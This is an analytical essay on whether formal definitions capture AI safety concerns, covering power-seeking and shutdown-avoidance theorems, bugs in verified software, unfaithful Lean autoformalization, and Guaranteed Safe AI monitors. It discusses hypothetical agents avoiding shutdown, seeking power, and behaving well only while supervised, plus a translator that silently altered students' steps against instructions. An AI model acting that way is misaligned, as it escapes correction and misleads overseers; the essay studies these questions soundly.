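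The theorem about shutdown depends on a symmetry. Suppose a robot can end up in any of four states and remain there forever: shut down, in the library, in the garage or in the garden. It maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so rewards along the way don't matter. The four states have the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. In six of the 24 possible orders, shutdown has the reward of 10, and the robot shuts down. In the other 18, or three quarters, it gets a higher average reward by avoiding shutdown.

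We can get the same answer without listing the orders. In any order where shutdown is best, swapping its reward with the library's makes the library best. Swapping with the garage or the garden works the same way, so each order that favours shutdown gives three that don't, and no order is produced twice. With $n$ alternatives to shutdown, the share of orders that favour avoiding it is $n/(n+1)$. The 2021 version of the theorem guaranteed only that the orders favouring shutdown can't be a majority, and a later paper added the stronger count.

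Turner and colleagues applied this to a position in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost kills the player if they go left. Going right keeps thousands of possible endings open, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

Seeking power isn't always optimal, even for these agents. Suppose one road leads to a junction from which an agent can reach three final states, and a second road leads more directly to two of them. The junction on the first road gives the agent more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But two thirds of the time, the best state is one of the two on the second road, so the first road is a detour.

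The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is optimal, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. It also gives every ordering of the rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues admitted that this equal weighting ignores designers' efforts to choose good rewards. They only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

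### Ngo's warning

In an online discussion with Turner around 2020, after the first version of the paper had appeared, Richard Ngo argued that it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, for example, would probably involve being born with a vast amount of knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Ngo compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet. Following one looks like skill in a very simple world, but nobody could ever compute one for anything like the real world, so a skilled agent there must be doing something quite different.

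Turner replied that this was like objecting to a physicist's model of a cow rolling downhill because real cows aren't spheres. He thought it better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences matter. Optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, and Turner expected some of the conclusions to carry over. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was sure Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a reasonably clever agent should notice this even if its policy isn't optimal.

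Ngo answered that a simple model isn't necessarily useful, and that some models, such as behaviourism in psychology, leave the people who study them understanding the subject less well. In his version of the analogy, Turner could only model the cow by making it infinitely heavy. The model then predicted that the cow would swallow the hill, though it appeared to predict that the cow would roll down it.

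He also doubted that the goals agents learn would resemble a random selection of reward functions. Neural networks might be good at learning rules and bad at learning to plan towards an outcome, in which case agents trained on almost any reward could do well without wanting power. Turner agreed that this was important, but he remained highly sceptical that his theory could make anyone's reasoning worse.

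This last objection makes the Kasparov example less convincing. We can predict that Kasparov won't lose in two moves because we know he is trying to win, but Ngo was asking whether training produces an agent that is trying to achieve anything in the world, and if so, what.

Turner eventually agreed with Ngo. In 2022 he argued that a trained agent isn't necessarily trying to get reward. Reward changes the network during training, and the finished network may pursue something else. In a note he added to the old discussion, probably that year or soon after, he wrote that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less influential than it could have been.

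Ngo had rejected Turner's model but shared Turner's concern about power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, also argues that many goals give an agent reasons to seek power, but it focuses on goals that a network might learn. An agent with the wrong goals could earn high rewards by behaving well while it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, then seek power more openly after training ended.

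### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that Turner's theorem does not require optimal agents. It replaced optimality with a property called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the values it assigns to outcomes, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

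In their example, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six orders, so a Pac-Man who chooses the best outcome survives in the other four. A Pac-Man who chooses the worst outcome also survives in four, because death is worst in only two. An agent that chooses at random among the outcomes above some threshold tends to survive too. All three tend to survive because swapping the values of two outcomes swaps the agent's chances of choosing them, and two of the three outcomes require staying alive. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that chooses death whatever its settings are.

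These agents choose outcomes, not individual moves. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man who moves at random will soon run into a ghost, but one who is trying to reach a randomly chosen ending usually has to survive for a while first.

Retargetability also helps explain why weak agents don't seem to seek power. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so rewarding it more for a sword than for a key doesn't change what it does if the sword is in another room. Better algorithms can explore the whole level, and their behaviour changes with the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods that work for many tasks. If so, sufficiently advanced training would produce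 power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward. This depends on different rewards giving agents different internal goals, which they describe as speculation.

The new definition is much easier to connect to real training than the old one. Turner suggested training agents in a simulation with many different rewards and checking whether their behaviour changes to match. Researchers can also look for methods that are hard to redirect. Turner's example is imitation, because an agent that copies ordinary human behaviour has no obvious setting that would make it pursue unusual outcomes. Perhaps nobody would have found retargetability without first proving the theorem about optimal agents and then asking which assumptions the proof needed. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem as mathematics, but not of using it to predict what trained agents will do.

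### Goals that fit the training

The 2022 theorem still counts all orderings of the rewards equally, although training makes some goals much more likely than others. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by counting only the goals, or reward functions, for which everything the agent learned to do in training was optimal.

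One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end were both fully consistent with that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in a new situation from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or carry on. Its training puts no limits on the rewards in these new states, so we can swap them as before and still have a goal that fits the training. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect other rewards repeatedly. Suppose it can reach the garden on its fifth step and stay there. Compared with a single immediate visit, its time in the garden is worth

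$$\gamma^4 + \gamma^5 + \gamma^6 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}$$

times as much. This is about 6.6 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only 0.125 if $\gamma$ is 0.5. As long as it is more than 1, swapping the two rewards turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. This is 75% for three states and 99% for 99.

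Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all and that it cares a lot about the future. They call all three simplifying assumptions and say they would like to see work on relaxing them.

Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible, and gives the example of finding someone else's albino snake unattended. Most people have never been in this situation, but they know not to steal the snake because they have learned about theft in general. Under the assumption, however, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal the albino one as to walk away. Thorstad argues that today's leading models learn general concepts such as theft and apply them fairly reliably to new cases. An agent that had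 learned to respect shutdown requests might therefore respect them in an unfamiliar situation.

CoinRun supports only part of this. The agent learned something simple and general, as Thorstad would expect, and didn't behave as if training had picked its goal at random from all those that fitted. But what it learned wasn't what its designers wanted. To predict how an agent will respond to an unfamiliar shutdown request, we would need to know which general lessons agents tend to learn in training, and we can't find that out by counting goals.

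### What the count leaves out

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) had already made a similar objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these four actions, helping her is best in only a quarter of the orders. This is the same calculation as for the robot and the library, but nobody would conclude that a decent person will probably harm her, because the number of bad options matters only if we have no idea how the person chooses.

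The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If there are 97 states in Dreamland and three outside it, a Dreamland state ranks first in 97% of the orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should choose to go there.

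Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one. That seems more sensible, but then we have to know how the agent values states before we can count them. The library might also contain thousands of states that differ only in where the robot is standing, and it is unclear why those should count separately if the Dreamland states don't.

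Thorstad's other main objection is that even a correct theorem about keeping options open would not show that AI is likely to disempower humanity. He would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might value its options without wanting them enough to cause a catastrophe. Turner's formal definition of power also differs from the ordinary meaning. Under that definition, an agent whose only goal is to be shut down has the most power when it is shut down.

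The best reply, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concedes that the earlier theorems make narrow assumptions, such as that an agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time. Tarsney instead considers an agent that makes a series of choices, with some chance events between them. It cares only about the final outcome and can rank the possible outcomes in any way. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he assigns values to the outcomes at random, without favouring any of them. He proves that several kinds of power are useful for most goals, and concludes that the informal claim has "at least an element of truth".

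But he also proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent can either choose freely between two outcomes or take a gamble, with a 50% chance of choosing among ten outcomes and a 50% chance of getting one it didn't choose. Which is better depends on how much more it values its favourite outcome than the others, so we can't predict its choice without knowing something about its goals. We can predict its choice much more confidently if it has a good chance of absolute power, because an agent that could have any outcome it liked couldn't do better, whatever its goals.

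That is worrying, since a very capable AI is the kind of agent most likely to have such a chance. But Tarsney still assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about. He thinks a default tendency to seek power would be dangerous if designers couldn't be confident that they had trained it away before releasing the agent. He doesn't try to show that they couldn't be confident, and says it is unclear how hard the tendency will be to train away. His theorem therefore addresses the complaint that the earlier results were too narrow, but not Thorstad's point that designers don't choose goals at random.

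### What Turner still believes

Turner still finds the theorems interesting, but he now thinks they apply to the goals an agent uses to plan within its own model of the world, not to the reward function it was trained with. On this reading, they are informative about agents that choose plans by their outcomes, such as the number of diamonds or paperclips produced. He prefers the 2022 paper because it has a chance of applying to realistic agents, and he has added disclaimers to the earlier one. Even so, he was reluctant to publicize the 2022 paper because he thought it would encourage people to worry about AI as a utility maximizer in a way he considers subtly misguided.

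In March 2024, Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that the field of AI alignment rests partly on confused ideas. He mainly criticized another counting argument, according to which AI is likely to scheme against people because many goals would give it a reason to. His own theorems don't reach that conclusion, but they also count goals, so predicting a trained agent's behavior from them requires knowing which goals training makes likely.

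## How often does a precise statement say the wrong thing? Verified software and machine-checked proofs

The theorems about power-seeking are correct, and the argument is over whether they apply to the agents people worry about. We can't estimate from one case how often precise statements go wrong. Software and mathematics provide some counts, because a computer can check every step of a proof in those fields. Most of the remaining mistakes should then be in what people chose to prove or assume.

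### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if one crashes or the network loses a message. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose builders had proved them correct. To prove a system correct, its builders write a specification of what it must do and what it may assume about the network and the disk. A program called a verifier then checks that the code meets the specification. A small amount of unverified code, the shim layer, connects the verified code to the operating system.

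Fonseca and his colleagues searched for more than eight months. They read the code, wrote test cases, and ran the systems with software that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk. They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the other two and for bugs that were common in unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 |
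| Shim layer | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |

All 11 bugs in the shim layer came from a mismatch between the proof's assumptions and what really happened. Verdi's server, for example, relied on each request arriving in one piece, and it could crash when only part of one arrived. The SSH proofs of 2002 didn't account for this possibility either. In another bug, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't rule this out because it didn't cover memory.

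The mistakes in the specifications did no immediate harm. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once, which matters because a network can deliver a request to withdraw money twice. The code did handle duplicates, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable this, the altered version still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the gap. The property they had promised was "linearizability", which has a formal definition but still left room for disagreement, and they said that as they understood it, it didn't include this requirement.

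The other mistake was in a test for Chapar. The test should have checked that anyone who can see a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. Instead it checked that the post wasn't blank, and only when the post already said "Uploaded", so it could never fail.

Altogether, 13 of the 16 bugs involved specifications or assumptions about the system's surroundings. Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are too few to give a reliable rate, and nobody knows how many the search missed. But the proofs clearly helped, since even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues also suggest testing a specification by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether the verifier reports an error. If it doesn't, the specification may lack a requirement.

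### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians who use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, face the same problem. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one its author intended.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from first-year calculus, that a continuous function $f$ on a compact set $K$ reaches a maximum. (An interval that includes its endpoints is compact.) A faithful version states that, if $K$ isn't empty,

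$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K: \; f(y) \le f(x).$$

In words, some point $x$ has a value at least as high as every other point's. If the translator forgets to say that $K$ isn't empty, the statement is false, because an empty set has no points at all. This mistake is fairly easy to discover, since nobody will manage to prove the theorem. A translator could also swap the first two parts:

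$$\forall y \in K \;\; \exists x \in K: \; f(y) \le f(x).$$

This only requires that for each point $y$, some point has a value at least as high. Every function satisfies it, continuous or not, because $y$ itself is such a point. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed and would accept a proof of the last one, but we would learn nothing about maximums from that proof. The problem is much like a trivial satisfier, except that the statement is trivial instead of the object.

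### Counting unfaithful statements

People increasingly have AI models translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested this on 227 statements from university textbooks. The best system, an agent based on GPT-5.2, produced 198 statements that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 as unfaithful to the originals. Three people then reviewed the rejected statements, and at least two of them agreed that 54 were real mistakes. So at least 27% of the statements that compiled differed in meaning from the textbook.

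Most of the agent's advantage in getting statements to compile came from being able to read Lean's error messages and try again. But nearly half of the extra statements failed the judges' test. An agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles may change the theorem, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same 227 statements, GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the results, but a further review found real mistakes in only 4. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work, though its verdicts on earlier cases had matched people's well. Textbook theorems are also about the easiest statements to translate, since their authors have usually worked out exactly what they mean.

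Translation is less reliable when the original contains mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system corrected it because the step wouldn't compile otherwise. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, mistakes included. An informal safety goal is probably more like a student's partly correct step than a textbook theorem. If a translator repairs the goal without saying so, people may get a valid proof of something they didn't ask for.

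Proofs that take little compute to generate can help expose such mistakes. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest whole number whose square is more than 50, and the translator leaves out "smallest". A computer can then prove that both 8 and 9 are answers, although the problem should have only one. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses this as a test. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated, and 5.4% of statements in an experiment with other translation systems, which sometimes received a wrong answer along with the problem. The true rates are probably higher, because the test only finds a mistake if the computer can prove two answers. It also depends on knowing that there should be only one answer, which is rarely so clear for a safety goal.

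Bad statements can also distort measures of progress. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a standard set of problems for testing AI provers contained 16 that nobody could prove as written, because of errors such as missing brackets. Others were much easier than the originals, for example because they covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. A model that proved one of these still got full credit.

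### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much people can trust a machine-checked proof when the statement isn't in doubt. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

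A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems that most Lean users build on. The volunteers answered four questions:

- Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people confirmed that it did.
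- Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Answering the last question required several checkers because Lean itself can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had presented a very short false proof that Lean accepted because of a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

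Only the first question required anyone to judge what the mathematics meant, and the statement is short: wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, the real part of the input is $1/2$. Mathematicians have worked with this conjecture since 1859. Someone who understood none of the proof could therefore still know what it proved. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks that also succeeded. But the 265-page guide to the proof that he posted two days after the proof's release still relied on the Lean code for the central inequality.

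Proofs are also becoming much quicker to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, for a theorem whose original proof had taken months to verify. But no library contains a vetted definition of "harms nobody" or "doesn't manipulate its users". Even if proofs come to take almost no effort, people who want a provably safe AI will still have to write that definition, and it will be the part most likely to be wrong.

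### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed using formal verification to control powerful AI. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, summarizes the plan in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI doesn't act on the world directly. Its proposals have to pass through a system with three parts:

- The world model describes what would happen as a result of each proposal.
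- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that, according to the world model, the proposal meets the specification.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling in a factory, and the specification requires a machine to stay below 50 degrees. The machine is at 43 degrees, and the AI proposes to reduce the cooling for an hour. The world model doesn't have to predict the exact temperature. If it predicts a rise of 2 to 6 degrees, the machine will reach 49 at most, so the verifier approves. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

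If the temperature can really rise by 8 degrees, the proof is still valid, but the machine can reach 51 degrees. The engineers could avoid this by widening the range to between 2 and 10 degrees, but the verifier would then reject a proposal that is usually safe. If they widened the range enough to cover everything they might have overlooked, the verifier might reject every useful proposal.

Ammann adds a safeguard for cases where the model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a simpler backup system if the two differ. The verifier then only needs to show that the AI will keep the machine in a state the backup can recover from, which is easier than proving that the AI will always be safe.

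### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that such proposals are oversold. He maintains a popular software testing tool and likes formal verification, but gave three reasons why it won't make AI safe.

His first reason is that nobody can prove anything useful about the billions of numbers inside an AI model. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't involve such proofs. Steve Omohundro, another author of the paper, compares the verifier to a gatekeeper. The AI can compute its answer by any method, but it must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification, and checking a proof takes little computation.

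The second objection is that reality is partly unknown, so verifying an AI against a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal, which he attributes to Omohundro and Max Tegmark, to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. He thinks that would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

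Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. This seems feasible, but the board would have to decide what is safe, and the proof wouldn't show whether the board had decided correctly. Ammann suggests a more ambitious test of whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Her test would be a cautious definition of "can't infect a person", but a virus that passed it could still destroy a staple crop.

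Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that people can at least inspect the assumptions in hers because they are written down. The history of SSH shows that this is an advantage, though one of SSH's written assumptions still went unnoticed for 21 years.

Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is to building only AI tools that produce verified software, instead of generally capable AI. He expects ordinary machine learning to outperform such software at many tasks. He also thinks someone would soon turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Omohundro agrees that this is a danger, and sees it as a reason to protect the world's infrastructure with verified systems before it happens.

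In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. He also said that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. His point about monitoring is a fair criticism of the name but not of the design, since the guarantee is only about the world model and the monitor is there in case that model is wrong.

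He also complained that advocates talk about simple, well-understood systems when asked whether the plan is feasible, and about dangerous near-future AI when asked why it matters. Ammann does say the method suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open-ended as conversation. Yet one of the dangers she wants to address is AI that exploits human psychology. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of that, and it is hard to see how they could. Keeping such an AI away from people might work but would rule out many of its uses.

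### Where the programme stands

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main attempt to put these ideas into practice, a program that runs from 2024 to 2027. David Dalrymple, who then ran the program, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had cancelled a plan to train specialized AI for the work because ordinary models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway.

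Ammann has since taken over the programme. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that training into tools for modelling and verification. It also no longer aims for an early international agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, an outcome Ammann now considers less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Hatfield-Dodds had supported this use of verification all along, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

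The plan acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that help people examine specifications, for example by finding surprising cases that a specification allows. One kind of specification Ammann has in mind would limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This is the inaction baseline from the research on impact penalties, and it has the same problem here. If a controller is already running a power grid, doing nothing may cause a blackout, so actions that also caused one could still meet the specification.

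## Can researchers tell early which definitions will work?

The pessimistic answer is no. Rogaway thinks people can judge a definition well only in retrospect, by how many others used it and whether they found anything interesting. One of his examples is NP-completeness, a definition from around 1971 that picks out the hardest problems in a large class. Rogaway is more impressed by how widely the term was later used than by the definition's elegance, which someone could have praised at the time. By 1995, over 6,000 papers a year used the term, more than used "compiler" or "database".

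Counting papers can't be enough, though. Researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, so the small-change definition of robustness is probably very popular by that measure. But its critics and defenders disagree about whether those papers found anything interesting. The verdict on a definition can also change over time. In 2012 Rogaway wrote that zero-knowledge proofs had been enormously influential among researchers but had hardly affected practice. Cryptocurrencies have since started to use them.

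Rogaway expects the first version of any complex definition to contain mistakes, so an early mistake isn't much of a warning either. He thinks a good definition has a central idea that stays the same when people change the details, as it did in key exchange. Researchers can test this early by deliberately varying the details. When Krakovna and her colleagues did so with impact penalties, the choice of baseline determined whether the agent took a customer's sushi.

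People who need a definition now can't wait for history to judge it, and they have proposed several tests.

### Checking the definition itself

The easiest test is to look for a trivial system that satisfies the definition. A risk score that flags people by rolling a die satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, because it flags the same share of every group, both among people who will reoffend and among those who won't. A reader of Altair's post suggested that an empty Python terminal is already a corrigible AI, since it does whatever you tell it to in Python. The reader felt that something was missing but found it hard to say what. With a fast enough problem solver behind it, the same terminal could prove theorems and design aircraft wings.

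Another test is whether people who start from different ideas arrive at the same definition, as they did with semantic security. In Wentworth's version, one person working alone writes down the reasons for choosing a formula, then checks whether a different formula would also satisfy them. Suppose we want a measure of shared information that is 0 when two signals are independent and 1 when they are identical. The correlation of $X$ and $Y$ meets both requirements, but so does the correlation of $X^3$ and $Y^3$, so we have no reason to prefer either. If we instead want the number of bits we save in sending $X$ to someone who already knows $Y$, only mutual information fits.

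A formula can look arbitrary just because nobody has stated the right requirement. One of Wentworth's readers complained that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, was no better motivated than the average plain distance. Another answered that variances add up. Take a coin worth $+1$ or $-1$, which has a variance of 1 and an average distance of 1. Two coins together give $-2$, 0, 0 or 2, so the variance is

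$$\frac{4+0+0+4}{4} = 2,$$

while the average distance is still 1. Anyone who needs to add up many independent errors therefore has a good reason to use the variance. The test can only be as good as the list of requirements, and people who are still confused about a concept will probably have a poor list.

Wentworth's advice to try at least three uses helps fill in the list. He compares this to triangulating a point on a map, and he looks for uses that seem as different as possible while still involving the same concept. Mutual information works well when the use is hiding a secret, at least against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but badly when the use is choosing a ladder. Suppose a wall is between 1 and 10 bricks high, with every height equally likely. Learning whether the number is even gives us one bit of information, and so does learning whether it is more than 5, but only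 the second helps us choose a ladder.

### Building and breaking

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, recommends alternating between two roles. He took the idea from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. The Builder proposes a plan for safe AI and states its assumptions. The Breaker looks for an assumption that could easily be false, or for a case in which all the assumptions hold and the plan still fails.

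Demski thinks this also shows people when to write a formal definition. Early on, the Breaker should be able to refute most plans with a plain example. When only fiddly technical objections remain, the plan is plausible enough that judging it requires more precision. The words to define are those that keep coming up when plans fail, such as "agent", "optimization" and "values".

A counterexample may be too unlikely to rule out a plan. If the Builder assumes that at least one of ten coins will land heads, the Breaker can reply that they might all land tails. The probability of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high for a plan meant to prevent a catastrophe. With a billion coins, it would be so low that the objection wouldn't matter.

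Turner worried that the game leads people to abandon good ideas because of speculative dangers. For example, if someone proposes training an agent by rewarding it for approaching diamonds, a Breaker might object that the agent could learn to care about the reward signal instead. Turner would rather find out which kinds of training produce which result than give up on rewards and invent something complicated. Demski answered that the Builder is free to run that experiment, though he doubted that results from today's systems would apply to much more capable ones. Turner then said his complaint was about how he remembered people playing the game, not necessarily about the game itself.

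Demski also finds Wentworth's idea of a True Name too restrictive. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, a True Name has to keep working under heavy optimization, which rules out definitions that work only up to a known limit. Demski's counterexample is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might take. If a person acting normally would cause a disaster one time in a million, this agent would do so at most one time in 10,000, because it chooses from a hundredth of the same actions. The guarantee gets weaker as the agent becomes more selective, and disappears if it always takes the best action. The theory specifies how much optimization is too much, so designers can stay below that point.

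Breakers can also miss a problem because they share the Builder's assumptions. Rogaway gives an example from hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string of, say, 160 bits. It should be impractical to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. But there are $2^{161}$ inputs of 161 bits and only $2^{160}$ outputs, so collisions exist. A very short program that prints one therefore also exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. If "secure" means that no efficient program finds a collision, no such function is secure.

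In 1987 Ivan Damgård wrote that theorists had to consider whole families of hash functions. The user picks one at random, and no single short program can store a collision for every member. This worked mathematically, but the hash functions people used didn't come in families. Rogaway took Damgård's claim as incontrovertible when he was a student, but in 2006 he pointed out that theorists could keep a single function and change their theorems instead. It is worthless to prove that a collision-finding program exists if someone can break a protocol, because such a program always exists. But a theorem can include explicit instructions for turning an attack on the protocol into a collision, so that anyone who breaks the protocol can also find a collision. He thought people had overlooked this alternative rather than considered and rejected it.

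### Examples or equations first

Christiano and Wentworth have disagreed about whether to look first for concrete cases or for a general definition. Christiano prefers to start with the hardest difficulties he can describe concretely, meaning that he can give examples of a difficulty and explain how it would make a particular approach fail, even if he can't state it formally. Wentworth objected that finding a concrete version faithful to the original worry may be the hardest part, and that Christiano's method assumes this has already been done. He would look for similar failures in several approaches and try to formalize what they have in common.

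Christiano accepted generalizing from failures, but he doubted that all the supposedly deep problems in alignment had been identified that way. He argued that if a pattern is real, people should be able to show it in a particular case. He imagined a cryptographer who wants to stop attackers from secretly relaying messages between two people, and a sceptic who replies that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The sceptic is right, but the cryptographer will get more done by working on a specific attack.

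A third participant saw little difference between the two methods, since good formal definitions and good examples each make the other easier to produce. This seems mostly right. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* (2024), Wentworth himself later advised dropping definitions from nonmathematical writing and using a few examples instead. He imagines asking a landlord what counts as a big dog and hearing "any dog that's not small". Even in mathematics, he thinks, choosing a definition often requires some informal work first.

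But starting with examples doesn't guarantee a good definition. Goldwasser and Micali started with encrypted messages that leaked information, and Szegedy and his colleagues started with photographs that fooled a network. Both were real failures, but an eavesdropper who can tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no" does obvious harm, while nobody has found a convincing case of a real attacker who is limited to changes too small to see.

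### Checking it against the world

Rogaway's experience suggests two more tests. A definition is more likely to work if it exposes faults in existing proposals, as the definition of authenticated encryption did with the NSA's scheme, or if practitioners already face the problem it addresses. When he worked at IBM, the security staff were very interested in Kerberos, but nobody could adequately explain to him what it was for. He assumed they weren't "nuts", which led to his work on key exchange. Rogaway also thinks theorists could have produced the modern definition of encryption ten or twenty years earlier by studying what practitioners were already trying to do.

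The last test is whether a formal model works the same way as the real system or only resembles it in some ideal limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticizes the common belief that a network trained to maximize something will maximize it. Networks have limited capacity, training data is incomplete, and training stops before finding the best settings, so no real network satisfies its objective perfectly. A theorem about perfect maximizers may therefore describe something that training never produces, which is close to Ngo's objection to the power-seeking theorem.

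*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related problem about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI exists outside its environment and has to be larger than it, whereas a real AI runs on a computer inside the world it is thinking about. Someone could unplug or copy a real AI, and neither possibility fits naturally into a model where the agent is outside its environment. One researcher who studies AIXI has defended it by arguing that networks that generalize well should eventually behave somewhat like it, but he admits that, at best, only rough guarantees would carry over to them.

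A definition that involves a limit can still be useful. Asymptotic security is about keys that grow forever, but cryptographers can usually convert its proofs into results about keys of a fixed size. The first power-seeking theorem is about optimal agents, and it gives researchers no similar way to work out how much its conclusion weakens as an agent gets further from optimal.

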